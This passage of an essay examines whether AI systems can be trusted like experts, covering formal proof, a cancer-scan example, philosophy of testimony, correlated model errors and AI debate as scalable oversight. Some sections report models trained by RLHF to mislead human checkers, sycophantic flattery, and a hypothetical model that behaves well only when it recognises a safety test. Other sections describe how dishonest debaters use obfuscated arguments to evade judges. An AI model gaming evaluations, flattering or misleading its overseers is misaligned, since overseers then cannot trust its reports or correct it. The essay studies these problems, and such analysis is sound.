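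One manuscript's claim, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, has since gained support from Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If that proof is right, every zero in the relevant region has real part exactly 1/2, so the claim must be true. That wouldn't show that the manuscript's own argument is sound.

Mathematicians are already using some results that nobody has fully checked. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium problem in geometry, had spared him some technical difficulties. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report, reports that the proof had not yet been verified and that Kim did not know whether anyone understood it. If the proof contains a mistake, any work that relies on it will have the same gap, as happened with the two manuscripts that depended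 on the sign error.

OpenAI could have reduced this problem by publishing the results with Lean proofs first, as Alex Townsend of Cornell University suggested. It could then have held back the others until they had a formal proof or a human had read them. Instead, it published everything at once, and mathematicians had to work out which manuscripts deserved their time. They would normally use the quality of the writing as a clue, but here it was little help. The mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him.

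### How far formal proof reaches

Formal proof works for any claim that someone can state precisely enough, including many claims about software. A programmer can prove, for example, that a sorting program returns the same items in increasing order for every possible list. The Lean project's own history mentions SampCert, a library of verified code that Amazon uses in a service for analysing shared data. The code adds random noise so that the results reveal little about any one person, and "little" has a mathematical definition that the code must meet.

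Yang, Chen and colleagues tested how much such proofs are worth in practice in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They fed random programs to a range of compilers, which translate programs into instructions a computer can run, and found more than 300 previously unknown bugs. One compiler, CompCert, came with a formal proof for most of its code, and the few bugs they found in it were all in parts the proof did not cover.

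Chess is as precise as mathematics, so "this pawn sacrifice wins by force" is a formal claim. Computers have worked out every possible game from positions with only a few pieces left, so they can settle the claim there. An ordinary middlegame has far too many continuations for this, so a club player still has to trust a grandmaster or an engine.

In medicine, a proof could show that an operation gives a patient the best chance of living five years if certain figures for its risks and benefits are correct. But it can't show that the figures are correct for him, because they come from trials on other people. Claims about which policy is fairest, or whether an essay is any good, are even harder to prove, because people disagree about how to state them formally. In such cases, a listener who can't follow an expert's argument might still learn something by questioning her, but no small program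 can check her answers.

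## Can an AI system be trusted in the way an expert is?

A proof assistant cannot determine whether a shadow on a chest scan is cancer. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to look for cancer in such scans, and the system does better than the radiologist who works with it. Of 2,000 patients, 200 have cancer. The system flags 180 of those 200 and 90 of the 1,800 healthy patients. On her own, the radiologist flags 160 of the patients with cancer and 180 of the healthy ones. Not even the system's developers can fully explain to her why it flags one scan and not another.

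A flag from the system has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.05, or 18, while a flag from the radiologist has one of 0.8/0.1, or 8. The system's output is therefore better evidence than her opinion. Philosophers disagree about whether she can trust it as her patients trust her, or only rely on it as she relies on a thermometer.

### Authority without beliefs

The philosopher Rico Hauswald argues that some AI systems can be *artificial epistemic authorities*. An authority is usually defined as someone whose superior knowledge or ability lets them inform us through testimony. Most philosophers think that testimony requires an intention to communicate, which current AI systems probably lack. As Bell (2026) explains in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Hauswald points out that people already defer to some things that don't testify or have no beliefs. He therefore defines authority so that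 it can include AI systems.

Lange reaches a similar conclusion in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, because he thinks authority depends on being reliable and in a better position to know. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions are. But Ferrario and his co-authors do allow AI systems a weak kind of authority in certain contexts, according to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* notice.

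Bell would keep the old definitions and treat an AI system as if it were a human testifier, as scientists use simplified models. The radiologist can do this without deciding whether the system believes anything. She can ask what she would want to know about a new colleague with the same results, and then whether that information would mean the same thing for a machine.

### Relying on a process nobody can follow

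In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) asked what could justify believing the results of a computer simulation with far too many steps to check. They took the problem from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who called a process *essentially* opaque to people if human limitations make it impossible for them to know everything relevant about it. An ordinary instrument, by contrast, is opaque to a user only until she learns how it works.

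Their answer, *computational reliabilism*, adapts the theory that Kappel used to explain trust among scientists. A researcher is justified in believing a simulation's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Unlike ordinary reliabilists, Durán and Formanek also want researchers to have reasons for thinking that it does, and list four sources:

- verification and validation, which means checking that the program correctly carries out the intended mathematics, and that its results match the world
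- robustness analysis, which means finding out whether models with different structures give the same result
- the past successes and failures of the techniques involved
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own

For example, they describe two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other whole populations linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak but differed by 5–10% on how much of the population it would affect, so their agreement supports the predicted timing better than the predicted size.

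Durán later extended the account from simulations to algorithms more widely. Validation works well for the scan system, because the hospital can compare the system's flags with biopsies. Verification is harder, because developers trained the system on examples without first writing down what a tumour looks like. A physicist who simulates the weather starts from equations and can check that the program solves them, but the scan system's developers have much less to check their program against. The case for relying on the system therefore rests mostly on its track record.

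That record can also hide serious problems. Suppose the 20 cancers the system missed were all the cancers in patients who had once had lung surgery. It would still have found 90% of cancers, but it would be useless for these patients. Durán and Formanek also require each source of evidence to be reliable. The biopsies, for instance, are only as good as the pathologists who examined them. They admit they can't say where this chain ends.

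In a passage quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Durán and Jongsma argue that some insight into an algorithm's inner workings is not enough to show that people can rely on it.

### Someone to hold responsible

Durán and a co-author, in a survey of the debate about trustworthy AI, call whatever trust requires beyond reliability the "extra factor". Koskinen (2023) identifies this factor as accountability in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*. Since Hardwig, philosophers of science have largely accepted that research depends on trust. Scientists trust colleagues not to invent data and to make acceptable value judgements, such as how many false alarms to accept for one more detected cancer. Only someone who can answer for their choices can betray this kind of trust.

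Trusting an instrument used to mean trusting the people who designed it. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers, and a radiologist who doesn't know how a scanner works trusts the designers who do. Koskinen argues that this kind of trust isn't possible with an essentially opaque AI system, because there is no one who fully understands how it reaches its results and can take responsibility for them.

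Koskinen illustrates the danger with a small, round, psychedelic-looking patch that Tom Brown and his colleagues designed. When they put it in a picture, image classifiers labelled the picture a toaster, whatever else was in it. The reason is still not entirely clear. A scientist would probably notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but might miss a subtler mistake.

Perhaps the radiologist and the system together could count as one expert, with the radiologist answering for both. Some philosophers say that she would then have to be able to notice the system's errors, which she often can't. Andy Clark thinks she doesn't need this ability, since people don't monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that scientists don't accept a colleague's memory or hunch as justification for a scientific claim. They want reasons that others can examine, which an opaque system may be unable to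 supply. Koskinen sees no problem if an AI system only suggests a hypothesis and scientists then justify it separately. A proof that a small program can check is a similar case.

Koskinen concludes that existing accounts of trust don't cover AI systems, not that scientists should stop using them. But accountability may require less understanding than this argument assumes. A drug company can answer for its trials without knowing why the drug works. Similarly, the manufacturer can answer for how it tested the scan system, the hospital for buying it, and the radiologist for how she uses it. Whoever chose how readily the system raises an alarm can answer for that too. Koskinen's argument is stronger when applied to the cancers the system misses, because nobody chose which ones those would be, although patients could still blame the manufacturer for not checking.

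Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, similarly argues that large language models can't be epistemic authorities if nobody can hold them accountable. Both claims seem too strong. Suppose two hospitals use the same system, but the manufacturer accepts responsibility for its mistakes in only one of them. At each hospital, 180 of the 270 patients the system flags have cancer, so a flagged patient who knows this should be equally worried at either. Responsibility matters more when patients can't see the figures, because a manufacturer that accepts responsibility for mistakes has more reason to test its product carefully.

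### Should the system's judgement replace the doctor's?

Lange uses the name *AI preemptionism* for the view that an AI authority's output should replace the user's own reasons. The track-record argument looks particularly strong here, because some systems are very accurate, don't get tired, and can improve much faster than a person.

But Lange thinks three standard objections to preemption are even stronger for AI systems than for people. A user who has seen a system succeed many times may assume it has considered everything she knows, whereas a human expert's limits are easier to notice.

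Lange thinks AI systems also make it harder to escape bad authorities when the systems select what people read and see, often without people noticing. A biased leader may contradict himself or visibly break the rules of his field, while an AI system may show no such signs of bias.

A doctor who defers to a colleague can often partly reconstruct the colleague's reasoning. If she defers to a system that gives only a verdict, she gives up her own reasons without learning any others.

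These objections apply to some systems more than others. The scan system doesn't choose what the radiologist reads, so the objection about bad authorities hardly applies to it. Chatbots often express doubt and give reasons, though those reasons may not describe how they reached the answer.

Lange prefers the total evidence view. To apply it, he says that the user should defer unless one of four conditions holds:

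| Reason not to defer | An example with the scan system | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The question is outside the area where the system has proved itself | The hospital has bought a different scanner | Which machines and patients the developers tested |
| There is evidence of bias or repeated errors | The system often misses tumours near the heart | What later happened to the patients it cleared |
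| A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | A second system clears a scan that the first one flagged | How reliable the second system is |
| The user has relevant evidence that the system probably didn't consider | An old infection left a scar on the patient's lung | What information the system received |

This rule is closer to preemption than Lange suggests. Suppose the radiologist sees a suspicious shadow on a scan that the system has cleared. The shadow is in the image the system examined, so it isn't new evidence, and her record is clearly worse than the system's. If no other condition holds, she should defer under the rule.

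Her opinion can still be valuable. The system clears 1,730 patients, 20 of whom have cancer. If her mistakes are independent of the system's, she will flag 16 of those 20, along with 171 of the 1,710 healthy patients. Her flag raises a cleared patient's chance of cancer from about 1% to about 9%, which may well justify another scan. If she tends to miss the same tumours as the system, her flag will raise that chance much less.

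Real radiologists find this kind of weighing difficult. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists an AI system's predictions, which did not uniformly improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, and didn't allow for the overlap between the two. The researchers concluded that unless doctors can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a doctor or the AI system than to both.

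Lange would object that doctors who stop judging cases themselves may lose the ability to do so, and he sees keeping them involved as an advantage of his view. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for this worry at four Polish colonoscopy centres that had started to use AI routinely. In examinations without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

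### Could a user tell when not to defer?

A hospital can find out most of what the table requires by reading the validation study, following up patients and asking what data the system receives. Lange thinks few current AI systems deserve the status of an authority, but some medical imaging systems come close if they have a narrow purpose, have passed rigorous clinical tests and let doctors question odd results.

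A patient who asks a chatbot about his scan is in a much worse position. He may know something he hasn't typed in, such as an old lung infection, and he can see when another chatbot disagrees. But he can't easily tell whether the second chatbot is about as reliable as the first, or whether the first has been shown to be reliable on questions like his. A chatbot may answer a question about a rare tumour as fluently as one about a common cold. He also can't tell from a single answer whether it repeatedly makes the same mistake.

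The conditions are therefore mainly useful to institutions that can monitor a system on behalf of its users. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* puts more of the burden on users and the public. It argues that when a mistake could have serious consequences, they can't responsibly just assume that a computational system is right, and have to assess its trustworthiness. For most members of the public, this will mean assessing whoever tested the system.

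### Do other AI systems agree?

The patient could also use the kinds of evidence that Goldman suggested for choosing between human experts. Bell notes that Hauswald calls the choice between rival AI systems the "subject/2-AI" problem and regards it as almost identical to the human version. The systems' arguments won't help the patient much if he can't assess them, since AI systems can be very persuasive. Agreement between systems looks more promising, but only if they don't tend to make the same mistakes.

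*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

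*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Some of this similarity may come from errors in the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will all give the correct answer and be marked as making the same mistake.

A made-up example shows why the overlap matters. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent and they choose wrong answers at random, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Out of 100 questions, they will agree on 70 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so an answer they agree on is right only 92% of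 the time. That is still better than one model's 80%, but the agreed answer is wrong about four times as often as the patient might expect if he assumed the mistakes were independent.

Human experts share teachers and textbooks too, and neither study compared models with people. Still, someone who asks five chatbots shouldn't count the answers as five independent opinions, even if five companies made them. Asking one chatbot five times is usually worse, because it can reveal a random slip but not a mistake the model makes every time.

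### Published evaluations

Published evaluations give people much of the evidence about an AI system that degrees and references give them about an expert. They have one advantage over a credential such as a medical degree, which shows how a doctor did in her examinations years ago. Researchers with access to an AI system can put thousands of new questions to the same version that people are using, and other researchers can repeat the test.

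However, an evaluation of one version of a model may not apply to the next. Developers also publish many of the results themselves, and they have an interest in good results, as a drug company does in a successful trial. A model may score well because the questions were in its training data.

The answer key can be a problem too, particularly when a system may be better than the people who wrote the key. Suppose the key comes from a panel of doctors who decide which of 100 scans show cancer and get five wrong. A perfect system will score 95%, while a system that gives the same answers as the doctors, including their mistakes, will score 100%. Biopsies would provide a better key, but doctors rarely perform them on patients who seem healthy.

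### What training rewards

Lange suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than people because they don't face social or economic pressures. This is plausible for a system that reads medical scans if its training rewarded it only for matching biopsy results. But developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people who can't check an answer may rate a pleasant or convincing one above a true one.

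Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training models on people's ratings, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. After this training, the models were no better at the tasks, but they were better at convincing people that their answers were right. Among people who had between three and ten minutes to check an answer, the rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about a long text and by 18.3% on programming problems.

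Training can also reward flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users.

A user can test whether a chatbot is telling him what he wants to hear. In one conversation he can say that he hopes to avoid an operation, and in a new one that he is keen to have it, while giving the same medical facts. This would be harder with a cardiologist, who would remember the first conversation. If the chatbot agrees with him both times, he learns almost nothing from its advice. The test won't detect a bias that doesn't depend on what the user wants, such as a tendency to recommend operations to everyone.

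### Track records made to order

Goldman's novice has to wait for experts to make predictions that he can check. With an AI system, researchers can create a track record in an afternoon. If a system gets 95% of 100 randomly chosen scans right, its true accuracy could easily be four percentage points higher or lower. With 10,000 scans, the margin falls to less than half a point. Researchers can also change one detail of a scan at a time, or add an artificial tumour to a scan of a healthy lung, and see whether the output changes. A radiologist would lose patience with so many repeated tests and would start to remember the scans.

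But these figures apply only to cases like those in the test. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training data. The networks could also identify which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Pneumonia was much more common at one of the hospitals, so a network could score well partly by recognising the hospital instead of the disease.

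It is even harder to know whether success on questions with known answers will carry over to questions without them. People have already settled the test questions, and developers can use similar ones to correct a model during training. Where nobody knows the answer, developers can reward only what seems right. A model that learned to find true answers and one that learned to find answers experts would accept could score the same on every test, and differ only where the experts are wrong or have no answer.

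Human experts can also do well on some questions and badly on others, but people have long experience of which human abilities go together. A radiologist who can interpret difficult scans can usually tell everyday objects apart too. An AI system's success on hard questions is a less dependable sign that it will succeed on easier or merely different ones.

A language model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one example of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The study does not show that models behave differently when they recognise a test.

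If models can recognise when they are being tested, passing a test is much weaker evidence that they are careful. Suppose a careful model passes a safety test 99% of the time and a careless one passes 20% of the time. A pass then favours the careful model by a likelihood ratio of about 5. But if the careless model recognises the test three-quarters of the time, and always behaves well when it does, it will pass 80% of the time and the ratio falls to about 1.2. Repeating the test thousands of times will measure the pass rate more precisely, but it won't show how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

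A hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by running the scan system on its ordinary patients for a year, without showing doctors the results, and then seeing who develops cancer. This tests the system on the same kind of cases it will handle in real use. Someone who asks an AI system whether a new theory of ageing is correct may have no such result to wait for, and may have to judge the answer by questioning the system.

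## Can a weaker judge get the truth from a stronger system by questioning its arguments?

Someone who could never have found an answer can sometimes check it easily. Few people can work out in their heads which two whole numbers multiply to give 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 does. Computer scientists use P for the class of problems that a computer can solve reasonably quickly, and NP for the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most believe that NP is the larger class, which would mean that some solutions are easier to check than to find.

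Many answers come with nothing that is easy to check. A grandmaster's pawn sacrifice, for example, is good only if there is a strong answer to every possible reply, and a beginner could never go through them all. But a well-chosen question can still help him test a claim that he couldn't judge by himself.

### Questions that a cheat cannot prepare for

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, he will always know. If they don't, he can only guess, because he can't predict her coin, and his chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore give her a likelihood ratio of about a million in favour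 of his claim, although she still can't see the colours.

This is an example of an *interactive proof*, in which a verifier with limited abilities tests a much more powerful prover she does not trust. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. Adi Shamir later proved that such questioning can settle any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In his method, the verifier turns the claim into equations and questions the prover about them, so the claim must be one that can be stated in exact mathematics, unlike a doctor's claim that a patient needs an operation.

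### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a method that could work in ordinary language. Instead of relying on the judge to think of good questions, they give a second AI system a reason to find fault with the first:

1. The judge puts a question to two equally capable AI systems.
2. Each system gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
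4. The judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. One system's win is the other's loss.

Developers would use the verdicts to train both systems. After training, they could ask for an answer without holding the debate.

In one of the paper's examples, two systems are asked where to go on holiday. The first answers Alaska and the second answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement might change the judge's mind, so the debate should stop only when neither system can say anything that would change it again. If the first system responds to Bali by switching to Hawaii, it should lose because it has abandoned its original answer.

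The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say experiments must determine whether this is true in a given setting, but arithmetic provides a clear case. Suppose a system says there are 169 prime numbers up to 1,000. There are 168, and the system has wrongly counted 901, which is 17 × 53. Its argument has 1,000 steps, one for each number, and only the step for 901 is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

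An opponent who knows where the mistake is can lead the judge to it. The opponent asks how many of the 169 primes are in each half of the range. The system's two figures must add up to 169, so at least one must be wrong. If it says 95 up to 500 and 74 above, the opponent challenges the 74, and the system has to split that range too. After about ten halvings only 901 is left, and the judge can check it herself. If the 1,000 steps were written out, the opponent could just point to 901. Halving is more useful when an argument is too long to write out, since a billion steps would need only about 30 halvings.

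The paper uses formulas to show what each extra statement adds. In them, H is the judge, who considers a question q and whatever the debaters have said, then answers yes or no. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Statements in the debate | Formula | What a "yes" means |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | The judge can answer the question unaided |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | There is an answer x that the judge can check |
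| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | There is an answer x that survives every objection y |
| Many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | There is an answer that survives every objection, every objection to its defence, and so on |

The first row corresponds to P and the second to NP. With enough statements and perfect play, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, as Shamir's verifier can.

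Perfect play is a strong assumption because real debaters, like chess players, can win from a bad position when their opponent blunders. Irving and colleagues argue that one game between two very strong players is still evidence about which moves were best, and that even a novice at Go can see who has the higher score at the end. Their proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they never miss a mistake.

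Debate also can't replace missing evidence. Two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge can't see the coin. In the paper's only experiment, the debaters could reveal real evidence. They argued about which digit someone had written, and the judge was a simple program that saw only a few pixels of the image. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

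### When neither side can find the flaw

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people debated physics problems in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters used several tricks, some of which had remedies. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and decide later what it had meant. With AI systems, developers could save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, then ask the copy what the statement means without telling it how the debate continued.

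Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a flaw that neither the judge nor the opposing debater can locate. Suppose, for example, that someone multiplies two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A fast test shows that the product is not prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the product is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none from X upwards. The opponent knows that this is false, but can't say which half is wrong without knowing something about where the factors are, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. If the debaters keep halving the range, they will almost certainly end up with numbers that aren't factors. The judge will check those and find that the dishonest debater was right about them.

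People can do much the same in ordinary language. The debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that this claim is true and supports his answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many rounds, either he is defending something true or he has many false claims that he is allowed to assume, and he doesn't need to know which claims are false.

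The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every argument like this, because an honest argument can look the same to her. An honest argument may also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can say that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Suppose she hears 100 arguments of 1,000 steps each. Fifty are sound, and the other fifty each contain one false step that no debater can find. If she checks 20 steps in each argument, she will expose about one bad argument. About half of the remaining 99 will still be bad if she accepts them, but she will lose 50 true conclusions if she rejects them.

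If an opponent would probably have missed a flaw in an argument, its failure to find one is weak evidence for the argument, just as a layperson's failure would be. In the example with primes, the honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the short proof behind the fast test would be easy to spot, but that a secret factor would be hard to find. Barnes and Christiano could find no similar way to tell honest from dishonest arguments about their physics problems.

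Some arguments are robust enough for a judge to check only a random sample of their steps. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and its conclusion holds unless at least 200 of them are false. If the conclusion fails, a judge who checks 20 random steps has a 99% chance of finding a false one. But Barnes and Christiano think that many important decisions don't have arguments this robust, or short enough to check in full. Experts often know things from experience that they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step. A grandmaster may be justifiably 90% sure that a sacrifice works without being able to write out an argument that a beginner could verify. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about AI systems, which may reach an answer in a few steps even when an argument that a person could judge would be far too long for them to produce.

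### Betting on the parts of an argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, make the opponent's job easier. The opponent only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw.

One system, the *prover*, breaks its claim into parts. The other, the *estimator*, gives probabilities for them. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimator's figure for it is too low or too high. It breaks this part down in turn, and they continue until what is left is simple enough for a person to judge. The prover's score for each bet is

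score = direction × (result − estimate)

where the direction is +1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high". In the last round, the result is 1 if the person judges the part to be true and 0 if not. In earlier rounds, it comes from the estimator's own figures for the smaller parts, so the estimator also loses points for being inconsistent.

Suppose the dishonest debater, as prover, says that a number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one range does contain a factor, but all ten are equally likely to be that range, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which it is. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. It can still be certain that the number isn't prime, because it is certain that one of the claims is false. If the prover picks a range and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1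 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. It can do better only if it knows something about where the factor is.

Now suppose the prover is right, all ten parts are true, and the estimator dishonestly gives each of them a probability of 90%. An honest prover with this information can bet on "too low" and gain 0.1 every time. But if the argument has 1,000 parts, the estimator can reject the conclusion while giving each part 99.9%, and the prover gains only 0.001. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong.

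If a conclusion needs all ten of its parts to be true, ρ is 10, because if each part has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%. The paper's example of a more stable argument is that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two-thirds of the studies find this, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before they were no longer a majority, so ρ is 4.

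The paper proves two results about an argument with d levels of parts:

- Suppose that the prover can answer every question in a stable argument for the right answer. It can then score at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- Suppose that the prover gives the right answer to only a fraction f of questions. An estimator that uses somewhat more computing power can then hold its average score to f/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by doing more work.

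A prover that is always right therefore scores better than one that is often wrong, if η is small enough. The limit on a dishonest prover holds even if its arguments are unstable or obfuscated. But an honest prover will lose if every argument it can find for the truth is unstable, so the method rejects some true conclusions.

These results assume that people judge the final small claims correctly and that the systems have learned to play very well. The method could also take an enormous amount of work. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, an honest prover is guaranteed an average score of only 1/256, so η must be smaller than that, and halving η takes about four times as much work. The estimator's work also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each level. That factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. Yet the method saves much work over checking the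 whole argument only when q is much larger than ρ.

An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, which came from its definition of stability. Three of the present authors found and corrected it.

Prover-estimator debate seems best suited to conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, such as a review of drug trials. It helps least with long chains of reasoning in which every step has to be right. Some of those chains are mathematical proofs, which a proof assistant can check instead.

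### Judges who could not see the story

Most of the early evidence that debate helps came from experiments where the debaters could read something the judge couldn't. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult questions about science-fiction stories, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. The judge never saw the story, but two people who had read it argued for opposite answers and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Twelve of the 19 participants were from New York University's debate team.

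For comparison, some judges talked to a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, a setup called *consultancy*. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. In the human debates, 46% of the judges' errors came from mistakes by the honest debater, and better debaters would make fewer of these. More skilful consultants would do more harm, because 52% of the errors in human consultancy came from consultants hiding the relevant evidence.

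A year later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate between AIs clearly helped judges answer similar questions. People who couldn't see the story were right 60% of the time without help and 88% with debate. Weaker AI judges improved from 48% to 76%.

These results are encouraging for a judge who lacks a document that the debaters can quote. But a judge may have all the information and lack the expertise to use it, like a patient who reads a cardiology journal and still does not know whether he needs an operation. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and others, Google DeepMind, 2024) included mathematics, programming and logic problems where weaker AI judges could see everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy when the consultant had to argue for a randomly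 chosen answer. However, debate gave mixed results on these problems compared with letting the judge answer unaided.

Consultancy is an easy method to beat because the adviser must lie half the time, which makes the advice almost useless to a judge who can't detect the lies. Later experiments have therefore often let the adviser choose which answer to defend.

### Judges who could see everything

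In chess, both players can see the whole board, so an adviser's only advantage is skill. In 2023 some members of the online forum LessWrong played a few games in which a weak player faced a stronger opponent and got suggestions from much stronger advisers, at least one honest and others secretly trying to make him lose. There were too few games to show how often such a player can succeed, but the set-up shows why it is difficult. An honest adviser can expose a crude blunder by showing that it loses a piece in two moves, but a subtler mistake may have no short refutation. And if the player gets bad advice on every move and recognises it nine times out of ten, he will still make about four bad moves in a 40-move game, any of which might lose it.

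*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a larger test of such a gap in skill, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model with access to the whole problem and the solution judged whether the solution was right. The critic was another copy of the stronger model and was free to agree, so neither copy had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong.

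Debate raised the judge's score in three of the five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points out of 100. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, and most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked less when there was a critic. In the cases the researchers reviewed, OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20B model worked through the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. Elasky and colleagues say it treated the critic's speech as testimony to summarise instead of a claim to verify. This defeats the purpose of debate as Sam Bowman explained it in his talk *Adversarial Scalable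 Oversight for Truthfulness*, where he hoped that people would come to understand why an answer is correct, with little need to defer to the system.

Even in the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so a judge that copied the critic would have done about as well. Checking should matter more when the critic is trying to mislead the judge, but this experiment didn't test that. With only five pairings, it is also hard to know whether the critic's advantage, the judge's habit of checking, or the models' general ability explains why some pairings succeeded.

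*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both people and AI systems as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, in arguments of up to 100 words. The judges chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. The study included 507 people in five conditions. The table compares its main results with those of the earlier experiments.

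| Experiment | Judge | What the judge lacked | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | The story | 74% (one adviser) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | The story | 60% (no help) | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Weaker AI models | The story | 48% (no help) | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Knowledge of the subject | 41% (before the debate) | 58% |
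| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Little, since it already knew most answers | 85% (before the debate) | 90% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Little, since it already knew most answers | 85% (before the debate) | 79% |

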